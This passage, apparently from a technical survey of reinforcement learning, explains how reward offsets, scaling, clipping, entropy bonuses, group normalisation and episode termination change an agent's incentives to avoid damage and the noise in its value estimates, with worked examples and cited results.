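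Kostrikov and colleagues then fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, which makes the reward, −log(1 − D), a positive constant with no information about the expert. An agent trained on this reward in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored about 1,000, which was around a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A respectable score in a task where falling ends the episode is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the demonstrations.

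The same positive reward failed completely in a task where a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues used the discriminator to assign a reward to the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. The value after the ending was then no longer fixed at zero, and the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

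Different implementations of the same algorithm can favour longer or shorter episodes. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. They ran three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert when the rewards were +1 and did worse than random when they were −1, while the third did the opposite.

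Freire and colleagues found a related fault in a program that learns rewards from people's preferences between short clips of behaviour. The program compared clips of equal length without accounting for those that ended the episode. As a result, every clip in these two tests received the same total reward, so the program learned nothing and kept its random initial reward. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

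A reward that can take either sign might avoid both biases. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) considers an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent can follow the expert until the last step and then loop, collecting R on every second step. Looping earns more than finishing when γ exceeds 0.618, and about 50 times as much when γ = 0.99. If non-expert actions earn −R, the loop has a negative return, so finishing is always better.

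The experiment compared the rewards in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert demonstrations and three random seeds. For three of these worlds, the table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task. In the empty room, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the room with four doors, opening any door ends the episode, but only opening the red one completes the task. In the last room, touching lava also ends the episode.

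| Reward during training | Empty room | Four doors | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive: −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative: log D | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the ending | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Either sign: log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. The constant negative reward was enough to solve the empty room, where the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal to the lava. Learning a reward for the state after the ending helped less here than it had with the robot arm. Jena and colleagues attribute this to using one absorbing state for every ending, which gives the agent the same reward after reaching the goal as after touching lava.

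With three seeds and 20 test episodes per seed, the difference between 93% and 97% is little evidence of a real effect, though the gap in the lava room is more persuasive. The argument for a reward that can be positive or negative also depends on the discriminator already being ideal. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training a discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy actions, so this reward starts out mostly negative and agents commonly learn to end episodes early.

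### Subtracting the average reward

A reward offset can make the best policy hard to learn even if it doesn't change which policy is best. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an endless loop through three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 for the other moves, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Almost all of each value is the constant 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which does not help the agent choose between actions. A critic still has to learn that constant for every state, and a small percentage error in it can hide the differences between the states' values.

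Reward centering removes the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before learning, which brings the three values down to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards. That average can be wrong when the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about, so Naik and colleagues also adjust the estimate with the TD error.

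One test of reward centring used an agent that accepts or rejects jobs arriving at a set of servers. At γ = 0.99, the typical size of the learned action values was 268 without centring and 0.42 with it. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward substantially changed how the ordinary agent learned, but made almost no difference to the agent with centring.

Large offsets impair learning far more than small ones. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks where rewards after a reset still count, and trained four standard algorithms ten times each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the algorithms' advantage over a random policy shrank by 55% to 96%. On the humanoid, three of the four did worse than a random policy. Centering the rewards removed the harm.

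Reward centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward, is safe in continuing tasks because the return never ends, but it changes the problem in an episodic task. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so every reward becomes zero after centering, and wandering forever is as good as going straight to the goal.

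The same thing happens to an agent that should avoid damage. In the running example with termination at damage, the average reward is 1, so the centred reward is 0 on every step. The value of continuing falls from 50.25 to 0, and the loss from termination falls from 49.75 to 0. The agent no longer has any reason to avoid damage unless the trainer has also attached a penalty. A trainer who adds centering only to stabilise the critic might therefore remove the whole deterrent by accident.

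One way to keep centering is to stop treating the reset as an ending. Wan and colleagues recorded a fall as an ordinary step that carries a penalty of 10 and returns the robot to its starting position. The robot can go on earning reward after a fall, so it loses little beyond the explicit penalty. When tested in this continuing task, humanoids trained with SAC on ordinary episodes earned 6.2 per step and fell 1.4 times in 10,000 steps, while those trained in the continuing task earned 8.0 per step and fell 164 times.

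Raising the penalty for a reset restored most of the agent's caution on the humanoid task. When Wan and colleagues increased it from 1 to 100, the SAC agent's falls dropped from 215 to 2.2 per 10,000 steps, while its reward, excluding reset penalties, stayed at about 7.6 per step. But on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, average falls with the same algorithm rose from 76 to 198, and the number varied greatly between runs.

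### Death at zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same effect in AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and no real computer could run it. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

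AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of dying on that step. They prove that the agent values its options the same way it would if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of zero. This zero doesn't have to be programmed in, because the missing probability adds nothing to the expected reward.

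Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment. If all rewards are zero or more, and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never chooses certain death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. When rewards run from 0 to 1, subtracting 1 from each, so that they run from −1 to 0, changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. The theorems do not cover a mix of positive and negative rewards, where the agent's choice depends on whether it expects continuing to be worth more than zero.

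Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards for AI safety. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, which could stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. Such an agent would itself be dangerous, and its designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

AIXI also has trouble learning how dangerous its environment is, since it only has evidence from steps it survived. Suppose it starts out giving equal credence to a safe world and an otherwise identical one with a 1% chance of death per step. After surviving 500 steps, it will favour the safe world by about 152 to 1, even if the dangerous one is real. A robot in training does not have this problem, because the learning rule retains information from earlier episodes that ended in damage.

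The reversal from avoiding death to seeking it depends on the reward after death being fixed at zero. Martin and colleagues note that a designer can instead add an explicit death state and choose its reward, say d per step forever. In the running example, the state after death is then worth 100d, and an agent that earns r per step avoids death whenever r is greater than d. At r = −1 and d = −2, dying now gives −1 − 198 = −199 and living gives −100, so the agent avoids death even though all its rewards are negative. Adding the same constant to both r and d does not change the agent's preference, but adding it to r alone, with d left at zero, can reverse it.

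The scale on which a trainer measures reward usually has no natural zero. In an endless task, shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so neither range implies that existing is better or worse than not existing. Once death is valued at zero, the choice of range does imply such a judgement. There is an argument for valuing death at zero, since an agent that no longer exists receives no reward, but few trainers make this judgement deliberately when they choose a reward range.

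## Reward scale, normalisation and clipping

Adding a constant to every reward can turn an agent that avoids damage into one that seeks it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor cannot. Call this factor k, the reward scale, and apply it to penalties as well as task rewards. Whatever happens in an episode, the return becomes

kRₜ₊₁ + γkRₜ₊₂ + γ²kRₜ₊₃ + … = kGₜ.

Every policy's expected return is therefore k times what it was. Because k is positive, the ranking of policies doesn't change, so the best policy stays the same. The proof also covers episodes that end at damage, since the value after termination is zero and k × 0 = 0. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) proves that repeated updates of the action values likewise converge to k times the original optimal values.

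In the running example, scaling rewards by k = 10 raises the value of the safe routine to 1,000 and the value lost on termination from 99 to 990. The risky routine, with a 0.01 chance of damage that ends the episode, has a value of 10x/0.0199. This exceeds 1,000 when x > 1.99, the same threshold as before scaling.

The proof assumes that k multiplies everything the agent maximises and that training finds the best policy. Trainers often break the first assumption without noticing, and no practical algorithm for large tasks is guaranteed to find the best policy.

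### Scaling the task reward but not the penalty

Suppose a trainer multiplies the task rewards by k and leaves the damage penalty at c. If the episode continues after damage, the risky routine is worth (kx − 0.01c)/0.01 and the safe one is worth 100k, so the agent chooses the risky routine when x > 1 + 0.01c/k. The table shows this threshold for c = 99.

| Factor k on task rewards | Penalty of 99, episode continues | Termination, no penalty | Termination and penalty of 99 |
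|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1.99 | 11.89 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.099 | 1.99 | 2.089 |
| 100 | 1.0099 | 1.99 | 1.9999 |

If task rewards are multiplied by k = 10 and the penalty stays the same, the agent will take a 1% risk of damage for only 10% more reward, whereas before it needed almost double. If damage ends the episode instead, the threshold doesn't change, because the agent loses future task reward, which grows with k.

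This can happen when a trainer raises the reward for speed late in a project and forgets to adjust the penalty. It can also happen without anyone changing a setting. Some training code divides the task reward by a running estimate of its spread, and another part of the program then adds a fixed penalty. If the spread doubles as the agent improves, k halves and the threshold rises from 1.99 to 2.98.

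### Clipping

Atari games award points on very different scales. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The standard remedy, which dates from the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, is to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that one learning rate can work for all the games. But the agent can then no longer distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out.

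Clipping can make a large gain and a small injury equal in size. Suppose a robot collects a prize worth 100 and then suffers an injury with a penalty of 2. Ignoring discounting, the return is 98. After clipping, the prize gives 1 and the injury −1, for a return of 0, so the robot would get a higher return by picking up a trinket worth 1 without getting hurt. If the prize and the injury fall on the same step, the program clips their sum from 98 to 1, and the injury no longer affects the reward. Clipping also removes differences in severity, since penalties of 2 and 200 both become −1.

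Clipping can make the agent too cautious or too willing to take risks, depending on the scale of the rewards before clipping. In the running example with a penalty of 99 and no termination, the safe reward of 1 is already at the limit, so clipping reduces any higher reward for the risky routine to 1 and the agent never takes the risk. If all rewards and penalties are first multiplied by 0.1, the safe reward is 0.1 and the risky one is 0.1x, both well inside the limits, but clipping still reduces the penalty from 9.9 to about 1. The agent then takes the risk when 0.99 × 0.1x − 0.01 > 0.1, or x > 1.11. Without clipping, the threshold would be 1.99 at either scale.

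Clipping limits each penalty to a magnitude of 1 but does not remove termination, which can still lose the agent up to 99 in discounted future reward at γ = 0.99. Termination is therefore usually a much stronger deterrent than any penalty the trainer can set in a task with clipped rewards.

Clipping can also change which policy is best when nothing harmful happens. Pohlen's team note that in a game of bowling with a single throw, clipping makes hitting one pin as good as hitting all ten. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man. In the setup it describes, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but clipping reduces both to 1.

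Clipping nevertheless remains hard to improve on. Sullivan and colleagues trained PPO on 57 Atari games with and without it. Adding stabilising techniques from another algorithm, DreamerV3, recovered most of the performance that PPO lost without clipping, but the results were still slightly worse than with clipping alone. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* also reports worse results on some games with unclipped rewards, and attributes this to the fact that removing clipping changes the problem. Clipping gives frequent small rewards the same weight as rare large ones, which can make a game easier to learn. Recent work still uses it. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, trains on rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and reports the raw game scores.

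An alternative is to compress the action values and leave the rewards alone. Pohlen and colleagues use the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z,

which shrinks large values far more than small ones but keeps their order. They prove that this preserves the best policy if the task is deterministic. Random damage breaks the guarantee. Suppose one action causes a certain harm of 8, and another has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100. The second is worse on average, with an expected harm of 10. But h(−8) = −2.08, while a 10% chance of h(−100) = −10.05 averages about −1.0, so an agent that learns the average compressed value chooses the gamble. Compressing large losses makes rare, severe damage look cheaper than it is.

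### Entropy bonuses and termination

Some algorithms, including SAC, give the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which helps it explore. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. Entropy is zero when the agent always picks the same action and ln n when it picks each of n actions with equal probability. The agent maximises G + αS, where S is the discounted sum of the entropies and the factor α is called the temperature.

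Multiplying the rewards by k does not multiply the entropy bonus, so the objective becomes kG + αS = k(G + (α/k)S). Scaling the rewards by k therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature α by k. At α = 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying both values by ten raises this to 99.995%.

The entropy bonus also changes how termination compares with a penalty. Suppose a task has no reward other than a penalty of 5 for damage, and only one of its four actions causes damage. If the episode continues in the same state after every action, the actions differ in value only by the penalty. The best policy causes damage on 0.22% of steps at α = 1 and on 17% at α = 10, because avoiding one of the four actions lowers entropy and the penalty no longer outweighs the lost bonus.

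If damage ends the episode, the agent also loses its future entropy bonuses, which are almost exactly α ln 3 per step. At γ = 0.99, their discounted total after this step is 0.99 × 100 × α ln 3, or about 109α. This loss is proportional to the temperature α, and the chance of damage stays below one in 10⁴⁰ at either temperature.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) use a grid world where an agent that falls off a cliff stays trapped but continues to collect entropy bonuses. A high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty for falling, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. In their tests with simulated robots, failure ended the episode. They describe this as equivalent to an additional penalty that scales automatically with the temperature, which reduces the explicit penalty the trainer needs.

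This argument can fail for continuous actions, such as motor torques, because their entropy can be negative. A torque drawn uniformly from an interval 0.1 units wide has an entropy of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. If a robot needs that much precision to stay upright, the entropy term acts as a penalty on every step. At a temperature of α = 0.5, it reduces a reward of 1 per step to −0.15, so the agent would do better to fail, and termination acts as a bonus that grows with the temperature.

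A higher temperature can also make a policy more robust. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum to lean as far as it could without tipping past 90 degrees. They then had each policy take its most likely action at every step, under random disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum torque. Averaged over 25 training runs, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 stayed within the limit in 16% of episodes, and those trained at 1.0 in all of them. The more robust policies leaned less and collected less reward. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, high temperatures sometimes produced a policy that just stood still.

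By the scaling argument, multiplying all the pendulum's rewards and penalties by ten at a temperature of 1.0 gives the same best policy as keeping the original rewards and lowering the temperature to 0.1. A trainer who rescales the reward could therefore lose most of this robustness even if the temperature stays the same.

### How scale reaches the optimiser

Reward scale affects learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. A critic's outputs usually start near zero. In the running example without damage, it must learn a value of 100, or 1,000 if the rewards are ten times as large. If it is trained on complete returns, the larger rewards raise its initial squared error from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The error's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the network's weights, becomes ten times as large. A learning rate that works well at one scale can therefore be unstable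 or far too slow at another.

The common optimiser Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which keeps its steps about the same length. A critic whose estimates start ten times further from their targets may therefore need many more steps.

When larger rewards increase the critic's gradient, gradient clipping can shrink the actor's gradient too. Standard PPO code limits the combined length of the two gradients to 0.5, according to *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). Suppose the actor's gradient has length 0.3 and the critic's 0.4, which gives a combined length of 0.5. If larger rewards raise the critic's to 4 while the code keeps the actor's at 0.3 by normalising its advantages, the combined length becomes 4.01. Clipping then divides both gradients by about eight, which reduces the actor's to 0.037. Adam partly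 compensates if the shrinkage is steady, but not if it varies from one update to the next.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of reward scale by multiplying the rewards by different constants for deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic algorithm. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01. The effects were large but inconsistent across tasks and factors, and they changed when the networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Since the best policy was the same at every scale, the failures came from the learning process.

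Engstrom's group tested a scheme that divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, so the scale adjusts during training. The scheme does not subtract the mean, so it avoids the change in incentives that reward centering causes in episodic tasks. The group trained two simulated walking robots with all 16 combinations of four implementation details, including reward scaling, using five random seeds and a range of learning rates. Only agents trained with reward scaling reached the highest rewards.

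The benefit of reward scaling may come from using a suitable scale, even if that scale stays fixed. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), multiplying rewards by a constant worked as well as updating the scale during training on simulated robot tasks. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on the humanoid, Walker and Hopper. The suggested explanation is that scaling matches the size of the rewards to the critic's initial estimates.

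The standard PPO code also clips rewards after scaling them, usually to within 5 or 10 of zero, which can reduce a damage penalty. If the running standard deviation is 5, the code scales a penalty of 99 to about −20 and then clips it to −10, which is equivalent to only 50 in the original units. In the running example without termination, the agent then accepts the risk for any x above 1.52 instead of 1.99. If the standard deviation is 20, the scaled penalty is about −5, so a limit of 10 doesn't affect it. The effective penalty can therefore change during training as the standard deviation changes.

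PopArt, the method in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, normalises the critic's targets instead of the rewards. The network's output f represents the value μ + σf, where μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the critic's value estimates stay the same. For example, with μ = 100 and σ = 20, an output of 0.5 represents a value of 110. If σ rises to 40, the output becomes 0.25, which still represents 110. Because PopArt adds the mean back, the value after termination remains zero in the original units and the agent's incentives do not change. On 57 Atari games, PopArt kept gradients within a much narrower range than training on unclipped rewards without it.

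Rewards alone can be a poor guide to the right scale. In the running example, the reward is 1 on every step, so its standard deviation is zero and the rewards can't be divided by it. But with a 0.01 chance of termination on each step and a correct critic, the TD error is about 0.5 on an ordinary step and −49.3 when the episode ends.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, account for endings by treating the discount factor as a variable that drops to zero on an episode's last step. They divide each TD error by σ, where

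σ² = variance of the reward + variance of the discount × mean squared return.

In the running example, the variance of the reward is 0, the variance of the discount is 0.0097 and the mean squared return is 3,350, so σ is 5.7. This estimate is close to the true standard deviation of the TD errors, which is 4.95. Across the 57 Atari games, the average loss without scaling ranged from below 0.01 to above 10,000, and the method brought it into a narrow band. The method rescales the errors but not the targets, so values keep their original meaning.

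Even simple scaling can give mixed results. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts a setting of a search algorithm while it runs. Dividing the agent's rewards by the size of the search problem helped at sizes 50 and 100 but worked poorly on larger problems. A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), combined this scaling with an adaptive reward offset and found no clear advantage over the offset alone. For any one problem size, the division multiplies the rewards by a constant, so it cannot change the best policy for that size.

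### Normalising within a group of answers

Language-model training often uses a kind of normalisation that removes scale completely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

There is no critic. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k scales the numerator and denominator of each advantage equally, so the advantages stay the same. But the strength of a penalty depends on the other rewards in the group.

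Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task in which success earns a reward of 10 and causing damage incurs a penalty of 1. If all four attempts fail and one causes damage, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. After normalisation, the harmful attempt has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have 0.58 each. A penalty of 0.01 or 100 would give the same advantages. If one of the harmless attempts succeeds, the rewards are 10, 0, 0 and −1. The harmful attempt then has an advantage of −0.72 and the harmless failures have −0.50 each, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.31 to 0.22.

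In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation can ruin training. A language model had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success. It also received a small reward as its predictions of the next observation became more accurate. When every attempt in a group failed, the division amplified this small reward into a full-strength training signal. With each coefficient Wang tried for the prediction reward (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the model learned to predict its observations almost perfectly, but its success rate fell to 1% or less. Removing only the division restored the success rate to its level without the prediction reward.

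Normalisation amplifies small penalties by the same algebra. Wang's runs included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and when this penalty is the main difference between failed attempts, its size also cancels out. The runs with this penalty but no prediction reward did not collapse, so amplification is not always harmful.

Dr. GRPO, a variant introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Removing the division also preserves the ratio between rewards and penalties, so in the group with no successes, a penalty 100 times as large has 100 times the effect.

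Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the objective when answers are simply right or wrong. If p is the probability of a right answer, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, increases p, while GRPO with large groups increases 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO, an improvement in p therefore counts 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 or 0.95 as at 0.5. If a right answer is one that causes no harm, GRPO puts more weight than Dr. GRPO on removing rare failures, but it still has to sample them. At p = 0.95, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers contain no failure, and neither method learns from those groups.

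Whether to keep the division also depends on how noisy the rewards are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved results when a learned model supplied noisy scores, because division magnifies noise when the scores are close together. Dropping it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division because it works as an adaptive step size.

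Another option is to normalise the reward for each goal separately and then add the results, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *GDPO*. They note that in a group of two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer satisfies one goal or both. With their method, satisfying both goals counts double. In an experiment on using software tools, it achieved better accuracy and formatting than GRPO. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation matched the improvement in accuracy, but the model failed to learn the required format.

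Normalising a damage penalty separately, by dividing it by its own standard deviation, removes its size, so penalties of 1 and 99 have the same effect. The trainer then has to express the seriousness of damage through a weight applied after the division. Liu and colleagues found that a model may still concentrate on the easier goal, regardless of the weights. They got better results by giving the easier reward only once the model had met a threshold on the harder one.

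## How random damage makes value estimates noisy

When damage is random, the same policy can collect very different returns. In the running example with a hazard of 0.01 and termination at damage, an agent that suffers damage after its first step gets a return of 1, while one that lasts 300 steps gets 95. The critic has to learn the mean of these returns, and it needs more experience when they vary more. How much they vary depends mainly on how much return the agent loses when damage occurs. Ending the episode adds no more noise than a penalty that causes the same loss.

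### The variance of the return

Let L be the amount by which damage on the current step lowers the expected return. If damage only ends the episode, L = γV, the expected return lost through termination. If damage only incurs a penalty, L = c. If it does both, L = γV + c.

Depending on whether damage occurs on this step, the expected return takes one of two values that lie L apart. With probabilities p and 1 − p, this contributes a variance of p(1 − p)L². Later steps add their own variance, and since discounting multiplies later reward by γ, it multiplies the variance by γ². Writing W for the variance of the return, termination gives

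W = γ²p(1 − p)V² + γ²(1 − p)W, so W = γ²p(1 − p)V²/(1 − γ²(1 − p)).

The last term contains 1 − p because an episode that has ended has no later variance. With a penalty c the episode always continues, so

W = p(1 − p)c² + γ²W, so W = p(1 − p)c²/(1 − γ²).

The table gives the results at p = 0.01. The last column is the standard deviation, L√(p(1 − p)), of the one-step learning target when the critic's estimate is correct.

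| At damage | Price L | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Standard deviation of one-step target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends | 49.75 | 50.25 | 28.7 | 4.95 |
| Penalty of 49.75, episode continues | 49.75 | 50.25 | 35.1 | 4.95 |
| Penalty of 1, episode continues | 1 | 99 | 0.7 | 0.0995 |
| Episode ends, with a penalty of 49.75 | 74.75 | 25.25 | 43.2 | 7.44 |

When the penalty equals the expected return lost through termination, the two methods give the same mean return and equally noisy one-step targets, but the penalty gives noisier returns because damage can recur. With a penalty of 49.75, an agent damaged three times in its first ten steps has a negative return. With termination, the return always lies between 1 and 100. At this hazard it is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its standard deviation is close to the 28.9 of a uniform distribution from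 0 to 100.

Termination makes returns noisy here because the agent loses a large amount of future reward when an episode ends. If the trainer subtracts 0.98 from every reward, the agent receives 0.02 per step, the value lost at termination falls to 0.995, and the standard deviation of the return falls from 28.7 to 0.57. Differences in reward between actions stay the same size, so they become much easier to detect. But the subtraction also removes most of the agent's reason to avoid damage.

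One-step targets vary much less than complete returns. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, splits the variance of the return into the variance of the immediate reward, the variance in value caused by the next state and action, and the expected variance of everything after that. A damage penalty adds noise to the immediate reward, and termination adds it to the value of the next state. A one-step target leaves out the variance from later steps because it uses a fixed estimate of the next state's value.

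### The effect of the hazard

With termination, the return varies most at an intermediate hazard.

| Hazard p | Mean return with termination | Standard deviation with termination | Standard deviation with a fixed penalty of 49.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 19.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 105.8 |

At a hazard of 0.1, damage is frequent but the agent has little future reward to lose. At 0.001, the agent loses 90 in future reward when damage occurs, but in most episodes it collects nearly the full return before then. The standard deviation peaks at 29.9, at a hazard of about 0.006. Under a fixed penalty, the loss from each damage event doesn't shrink as damage becomes more frequent, so the noise keeps growing until damage occurs on half of all steps.

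An agent that learns to avoid damage can therefore face noisier returns as it improves. If its hazard falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the standard deviation under termination rises from 1.4 to 28.7, and it declines only once damage becomes even rarer. A learning rate that works well early in training may be too high later.

*An Inequality for Variances of the Discounted Rewards* (Feinberg and Fei, 2009) gives a continuous-time version of this calculation, in which a process earns reward at a constant rate until it ends at a random time. If the discount rate is a and endings occur at rate λ, the variance of the total discounted reward is λ/((λ + a)²(λ + 2a)). This is largest when λ is about 0.62 times a, so the ending rate that produces the most noise depends on the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers that rate by a factor of about ten.

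Their main theorem also limits the earlier equivalence between hazard and discounting. The mean returns are the same, but random stopping gives at least as much variance. Once the sequence of rewards is known, the discounted total is fixed, while the total up to a random stop still depends on chance. For example, three tasks with a reward of 1 per step all have a mean return of 50.25:

- With a discount factor of 0.9801 and no hazard, the standard deviation is 0.
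- With a discount factor of 0.99 and a hazard of 0.01, it is 28.7.
- With no discounting and a hazard of 0.0199, it is 49.75.

When the hazard is known, a program can therefore include it in the discount factor and avoid the noise of sampling it. Tennenholtz and colleagues do something similar by estimating the probability of a stop, though an error in that estimate causes an error in the values.

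### How much experience the agent needs

Suppose two actions have the same hazard, but one earns 0.05 more reward. The standard error is the typical error of an average of one-step targets. With a damage penalty of 49.75, a single target has a standard deviation of 4.95, so reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes (4.95/0.05)², or about 9,800 samples. With a penalty of 1, it takes 4. Estimates with a standard error as large as the difference are still weak evidence of which action is better, and halving the error takes four times as many samples at either penalty.

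These numbers are for one-step targets and a correct critic. If the agent instead averages complete returns from episodes that end at damage, it needs about 330,000 episodes to reach the same standard error.

When damage causes a large loss of return, an ordinary difference in reward is hard to detect because a tiny difference in hazard would cancel it out. If the loss is 49.75, an extra hazard of 0.001 cancels out about 0.05 of additional reward. Unless the agent already knows that the two actions have equal hazards, it has to estimate the hazards to within about 0.001 before it can tell which action is better. If the loss is 1, it would take an extra hazard of 0.05 to cancel out the same reward.

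Changing the penalty does not make the hazards easier to compare. Suppose one action's hazard is greater by 0.005. At a penalty of 49.75, this lowers its expected target by 0.249, and the noise is 4.95. At a penalty of 1, it lowers the target by 0.005, and the noise is 0.0995. The ratio of the noise to the difference is the same, so both cases take about 396 samples. In general, the number of samples is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the difference in hazard, where p is the hazard, so it does not depend on the penalty.

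That cancellation requires damage to be the only source of noise. In the next table, the ordinary reward also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Difference to detect | Price 49.75 | Price 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in reward, no other noise | 9,800 samples | 4 samples |
| 0.005 in hazard, no other noise | 396 | 396 |
| 0.05 in reward, with reward noise | 10,200 | 404 |
| 0.005 in hazard, with reward noise | 412 | 40,400 |

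When rewards are noisy, a small penalty makes the effect of damage hard to detect. The trainer then has to choose between learning quickly about reward and learning quickly about damage, unless the program estimates the two separately.

Values are hardest to estimate when damage is rare and severe. Suppose one design has a penalty of 100 and a hazard of 0.01, and another has a penalty of one million and a hazard of one in a million. Both reduce the agent's reward by 1 per step on average. Detecting a reward difference of 0.05 takes about 40,000 samples in the first design and about 400 million in the second. *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance* (Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known helicopter-hovering task with a crash penalty of the same size as the second design's.

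Danger can be hard to learn about even when the variance of the return is low. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must discover which actions are unsafe while they learn about rewards. An action may have a small chance of leading to a state with no safe way forward, which adds little to the variance but takes the agent many attempts to discover. If the chance is one in 10,000, the agent has a 37% chance of seeing no bad outcome in 10,000 attempts.

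Zuo and colleagues' algorithm therefore explores rewards less when the observed variance is low, but ignores observed variance when judging safety, because an unsafe action can give consistent results until its first bad outcome. They prove that the reward lost during learning must depend on both the variance of returns under safe policies and the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions. Safety constraints can also make learning easier by ruling out random branches. In the running example, an agent that keeps to the safe routine always gets a return of 100.

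### Noise, critic error and bias

*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) calls the variance of the return "internal variance" and the variance of an estimate of the mean return "parametric variance". Parametric variance shrinks with more data.

Mannor and colleagues give the example of a mail-order company that wants to know the future profit from a customer. The company has about 1.7 million customers, so individual luck averages out and only the parametric variance matters. The estimated profit was $5.88. When the researchers repeated the estimate on separate parts of the data, its standard deviation was 5.1% of that figure with 1.5 million transactions per part, and still 2.9% with 16 million.

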